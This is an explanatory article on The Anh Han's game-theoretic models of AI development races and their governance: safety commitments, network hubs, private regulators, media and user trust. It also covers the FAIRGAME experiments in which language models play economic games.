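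The effect depends on hubs earning more than other developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues added up each developer's payoffs from all its races, so a hub with a hundred neighbours could earn far more than a developer with two, and its neighbours would copy it. When they divided each developer's total by its number of neighbours, the results were roughly the same as on the grid. Whether the finding applies to real companies therefore depends on whether competing in more markets makes a company more successful overall or just divides its resources.

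Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers in the model permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In the dilemma zone of a short race, this sharply reduced unsafe development among the others. In the innovation zone the reduction was only gradual, so a regulator unsure of the risk could target the hubs without losing much innovation. The effect was much stronger in long races, where making only the largest hub permanently safe, one developer in a thousand, usually made the whole population safe, even where risk-taking would have been better for everyone.

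### Sanctions only for broken promises

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues returned to the idea that had won the grant. In their model, each developer decides before a race whether to commit to safety, and the commitment holds only if both agree. Developers who refuse may ignore safety without penalty. If a developer commits and then ignores safety, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down.

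The most important strategy is a punisher who develops safely with a committed rival, sanctions rivals who break their commitment, and races unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit. When a punisher meets a refuser, both are unsafe and earn the same. They differ in how they do against their own type, since two punishers get the all-safe payoff and two refusers get the all-unsafe payoff. Apart from the small payoff lost by committing, punishers therefore have the advantage over refusers whenever all-safe development gives a higher payoff, which happens when p > 1 − 1/s. Above this same threshold, safety is better for everyone, so with commitments the behaviour that spreads is the one developers as a whole would prefer, without anyone having to measure the risk.

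The simulations largely confirm this. Refusers prevailed when the risk was low, and punishers prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without making any commitment. Sanctions that slowed the punisher little and the offender a lot had caused over-regulation when they applied to everyone, but now developers in the innovation zone continued to act unsafely under them. Results were similar when an institution imposed the sanctions. However, when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers survived by committing to safety and then breaking the commitment.

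The scheme still needs somebody who can notice a broken commitment and slow the offender down. It also relies on punishers to keep refusers in check by racing unsafely against them. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe winner of such a race is likely to suffer a disaster. This is tolerable in the model because disasters harm only the developers.

In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), Han presents voluntary commitment as his group's answer to over-regulation. He adds that it would be important to study the combined effects of incentives and commitments when developers are on complex networks.

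### Who pays for a disaster?

All these results start from the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer who ignored safety. In the 2019 agenda, Han and colleagues defended this assumption by contrasting AI with climate change, where everyone shares the damage. They argued that the risk in an AI race falls more on individual teams, since a team that often ignores safety is more likely to have its own product fail.

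In the supplement to the race model, Han and colleagues also tested the assumption by letting a disaster destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff. In a short race, this changed neither threshold. That result offers limited reassurance, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize. In the example above, fully shared risk reduces the safe developer's payoff from 0.6 to 0.24 per round.

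In a long race, sharing the risk made unsafe development more common because safe developers now suffered when their rivals were careless. Without detection, the risk at which conditionally safe developers gain the advantage rose from 0.25 to 0.5. Safety is better for everyone above that same level of risk, so the dilemma disappeared. Han and colleagues consider this an improvement in social welfare.

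None of these versions includes people outside the race. Social welfare is the developers' average payoff, and a disaster can at worst wipe out what they have earned. At a risk of 0.1, unsafe development gives higher social welfare in the model. If a disaster also harmed the public, all-safe development would become better once that harm exceeded about 2.4 times what the developers stood to win. A disaster on the scale that worries the Future of Life Institute would do far more harm than that, and the innovation zone would shrink to almost nothing.

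Adding more developers also strengthens the case for regulation. The point at which safety is better for everyone in a short race stays at 1 − 1/s, but one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. With N developers, safety spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)s).

With s = 1.5, this again gives 0.78 for two developers, and it gives 0.94 for five. The dilemma zone in a five-way race therefore covers risks from 0.33 to 0.94.

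## What has he argued and worked on as a professor?

In his Future of Life Institute profile, Han writes that the global risks from AI "can be even existential". He also says his group's models help establish what level of risk is acceptable, so that governments can avoid over-regulation. He doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The profile has no date, but it lists a paper from April 2021, so he must have written or updated it after that.

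He made that statement alone. His joint work from around the same time is less about catastrophe. In the main model of the 2019 race paper, for instance, a disaster ruins only the developer who caused it. In March 2021, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts presented the same research to a wider public in *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, published on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. They mention discrimination and autonomous weapons as harms that regulation might prevent, but also warn that heavy regulation could deprive society of better cancer diagnosis.

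The article divides AI races into "sprints" and "marathons". In the simulated sprints, developers who ignored safety always won, so the three recommend regulating sprints first. Regulating marathons is less urgent and can hold back useful technology.

This simplifies the full model, in which a short race needs regulation only when the risk falls in the dilemma zone. A regulator who judged races only by their length would restrict some short races that are better left unregulated.

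Han's later joint papers lean more towards regulation. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) argue that even fairly safety-minded labs face too much competition to strike the best balance between speed and safety. They want governments to build up their own ability to assess large AI systems, and suggest that public regulators might monitor the size of training runs. Han is the corresponding author, but he shares these recommendations with ten co-authors.

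### Who paid for the later work

The first Future of Life Institute project ended by mid-2021. Several smaller awards and one large one supported Han's research from 2020 on.

| Years | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Leverhulme Trust | £54,000 | Fellowship on incentives for keeping commitments |
| 2021 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $10,000 | Trial collaboration |
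| 2022 | EPSRC and the Alan Turing Institute | £24,000 | Network development award, which Han co-led |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 14,000 and 13,500, probably in dollars | Two AI safety mini-grants |
| 2024–2026 | EPSRC | £271,000 | Evolutionary game theory under uncertainty |

EPSRC is the British public funder of engineering and physical sciences, and the Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. The Berkeley initiative is a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk.

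With the Leverhulme fellowship, Han returned to the subject of his doctorate. In 2022 he published a paper on that subject as sole author, with its conclusion in the subtitle: "ensuring participation is as important as enhancing compliance".

The largest grant funds mathematics, not AI specifically. Evolutionary game theory usually treats payoffs as exact numbers, although real payoffs vary and people can only estimate them. The project develops methods for games with random or partly unknown payoffs. Teesside University's *EPSRC standard grant "Evolutionary Game Theory Under Uncertainty"* lists the project as running from 1 February 2024 to 28 February 2026, but also lists it as active.

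The dates of the mini-grants don't quite match either. Han received them in January and June 2023, but Teesside University's *Future of Life Institute grant "AI Governance Modelling Workshop"* has a start date of 1 December 2023. The grant was for a workshop on modelling AI governance and regulation, and Alalawi and colleagues produced their paper at a workshop with the same name as the grant.

Some of his other funded work has nothing to do with AI risk. Between 2020 and 2022, for example, he was the lead modeller on a £50,000 project about paying pregnant smokers to quit.

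Han says the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites research from his first Future of Life Institute project. The report has more than 650 references, so a citation there is only modest recognition.

### A race with only one winner

Han acknowledges the main weakness of race models in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), written with Leibo and five others: existing models mostly assume the winner takes everything. In practice, freely available AI models such as Llama coexist with commercial ones and serve different customers. Developers can also share safety tests, or agree in advance to share extraordinary profits, as in a proposal called the Windfall Clause.

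The assumption matters a great deal in Han's own model. With the speeds used earlier, if the slower developer in a short race still finished and got a quarter of the prize, safety would spread at any risk above 0.6, instead of 0.78. If the slower developer got half, the threshold would fall to 0.33, which is also the point at which safety becomes better for developers as a whole, so the dilemma zone would disappear.

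Han and colleagues also call the models incomplete because they leave out the society around the developers. Customers may refuse to use a system they don't trust, and a scandal may change what developers find profitable.

However, they keep one of the old assumptions. They argue that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas countries with nuclear weapons are less exposed to accidents with their own arsenals. This is hard to reconcile with the existential risks mentioned in Han's profile, which would affect everyone.

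The regulation of AI is one of six research directions in the paper. The others are cooperation in mixed populations of people and machines, machine-made culture, the effect of language on behaviour, delegation to AI, and how people and machines form judgments differently. Han and Valerio Capraro of the University of Milan-Bicocca, who has worked on games in which the wording affects people's choices, are the corresponding authors.

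By the time they published these criticisms, Han had spent three years adding the missing parts of society to his models.

### Paying auditors who find nothing

The first addition was private regulators. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private firms to check their compliance. In *Both eyes open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han asked how governments should pay these firms. Bova, the lead author, and Di Stefano both work at Teesside and have co-written most of the later governance papers.

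In their model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection, which reduces its profit by 1. A regulator with good detection often catches unsafe companies and slows them down, while one without it catches none. The companies compete as in the race model, but they see how good their regulator is before deciding whether to act safely.

One obvious scheme is to pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. But if companies behave well whenever their regulator is good, a good regulator catches nobody and earns no bounties. It loses the 1 it invested, while a bad regulator breaks even, so no regulator has a reason to be good.

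Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator an amount g unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. A good regulator with well-behaved companies now earns g − 1. A bad regulator, whose companies take risks, earns nothing if the government finds out. Investing in detection therefore pays when g is more than 1.

Good regulators can still slow development when the risk is low, so Bova and colleagues advise against generous payments unless an accident would do a lot of harm to outsiders. They found that a regulatory market balances the danger of slowing low-risk development against the risk of disaster better than direct government regulation. But vigilant incentives work only if the government can discover what a private regulator missed, which requires some of the expertise the market was supposed to provide.

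### Users who insist on good regulation

*Trust AI Regulation?* added users. Its authors include Manh Hong Duong, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham; Simon Powers, who had already argued that regulation alone would not produce justified trust in AI; and Theodor Cimpeanu, who led the earlier study of races on networks. Cimpeanu had moved from Teesside to St Andrews by then, and he and Powers both now work at Stirling.

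Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator, and players copy successful members of their own group. The user decides whether to adopt an AI system, the developer whether to make it safe, and the regulator whether to enforce the rules. In the main examples, a user gains 4 from a safe system and a developer earns 4 from a sale. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5, and the fine for an unsafe system is 1.5. The regulator gets 4 in funding when the user adopts the system, and spends 0.5 if it enforces the rules.

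In the basic version of the model, regulators always do better by cutting corners, because they get the same funding either way. Larger fines make no difference if regulators don't impose them. Users stop adopting AI altogether when unsafe AI would harm them.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two solutions. The first was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which can lead to a cycle. Regulators enforce the rules, so developers become safe. Regulators then have nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns.

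The second solution worked better. If users adopt a system only when its regulator has a good reputation, a regulator who enforces the rules on a safe developer earns 3.5 (4 minus an enforcement cost of 0.5), and one who cuts corners earns nothing. Enforcement, safe development and adoption then become stable together. But if enforcement costs 5, a good regulator loses 1 and the solution fails. Users who insist on good regulation then go without AI, including systems that would have done them some good even if unsafe.

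Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that this model doesn't fully capture the race between companies. It therefore addresses the second criticism of the race models better than the first.

### The media as a regulator

Users also need a way to find out who is trustworthy. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues added commentators, such as journalists, who can either investigate or guess. The final version appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2026.

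If commentators reliably investigate developers, unsafe developers can't sell anything. Developers then become safe without formal regulation, and regulators stop enforcing the rules. If commentators investigate the regulators instead, formal regulation remains necessary.

However, commentators investigate only if it pays. In the main examples, a guess is right half the time and a wrong one costs the commentator 1 in reputation. When everyone follows their advice, investigating beats guessing if

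(reward for a correct report + 1) / 2 > cost of investigating.

Any reward is enough if investigating costs 0.5, but the reward must be above 9 if it costs 5. When the rewards and penalties were too small, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, removed the formal regulator altogether. Users can pay for a good news outlet, which identifies safe and unsafe developers correctly with probability q, or follow a free one that guesses. If everyone follows the good outlet, a safe developer sells to a share q of users and an unsafe one to a share 1 − q. With b as the income from a sale and c as the cost of safety, being safe is more profitable when

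(2q − 1)b > c.

If safety costs half of what a sale brings in, for example, the outlet must be right more than 75% of the time.

In some simulations, the media made AI safe and widely used. They failed when reports were unreliable, or when either news or safety was too expensive. Under the model's payoffs, users also have a reason to stop paying for news once nearly all products are safe, because people who adopt everything save the price of the news and never reject a good product by mistake. As these people replace the paying readers, unsafe development becomes profitable again. Plain cooperators undermine proposers in much the same way in Han's commitment game.

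### Language models as players

The players in all these models follow simple rules. Since 2025, Han and his collaborators have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to make some of the decisions.

They do this with a program called FAIRGAME, which turns a game's rules and payoffs into written instructions and records what the language models choose. Alessio Buscemi of the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology and Daniele Proverbio of the University of Trento led its development. In their 2025 paper *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. The models played ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin, and made 72,000 decisions in total.

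One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with penalties instead of rewards. In the standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the other player gets 10. Buscemi and colleagues also told each player to be either cooperative or selfish.

On average, the models defected more when mutual cooperation had a smaller advantage over mutual defection, as game theory would suggest. But the language of the instructions also changed the results, even when the payoffs were the same. Mistral's model was the least consistent across languages in the other game, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

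It isn't clear why the models played as they did. Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story, without numbers, about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together. The models still cooperated a lot, and when asked, they correctly identified the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. They may have been drawing on what they had read about the game. A language model in the role of a company may likewise reproduce textbook answers instead of doing what a company would do. Much newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

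The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper Awards at the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to Teesside University's *FAIRGAME* (2026).

Balabanova and colleagues used the program to compare language models' choices with their own theory. Models from OpenAI and Mistral played the user, developer, regulator and commentator in single-round games. As the theory predicted, commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high enough. But regulators mostly cut corners even when commentators were investigating them, which the theory did not predict.

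A later extension of FAIRGAME, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), adds group games and uses machine learning to infer the language models' strategies and intentions from their moves. Intention recognition was also the subject of Han's doctorate.

### Trust over many rounds

From 23 to 25 March 2026, Han's university, Teesside, hosted another workshop on AI governance modelling, where researchers were to design new models and simulate them with language models. The university's list of 29 participants includes Duong, Powers, Bova, Di Stefano, Buscemi, Proverbio and Fernando Santos of the University of Amsterdam, who is not the Francisco Santos of Han's Lisbon years.

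*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month whose 24 authors are all on that list, studies what happens when users deal with the same developer repeatedly. It defines trust as checking less often, an idea Han and Powers helped develop in earlier work. Some users always adopt the system and never check it. Others check it and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Some of these check every time, while others check only occasionally after a run of good results.

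Suppose a developer earns b each time someone uses its system, safety costs c and the fine for being unsafe is v. If users trust blindly, a safe developer earns b − c per round and an unsafe one earns b − v, so only a fine larger than c makes safety worthwhile. If users check and leave after the first bad experience, an unsafe developer earns b − v just once, and over many rounds safety can be more profitable even with a smaller fine. But checking takes effort, so when every system is safe, users who never check do slightly better and gradually replace those who check.

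Bashir and colleagues found three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The third required checking to be cheap enough for users to do it at least occasionally, and fines for unsafe systems to exceed the cost of making them safe. They therefore recommend that policymakers keep the cost of checking AI systems low and impose meaningful penalties for unsafe ones.
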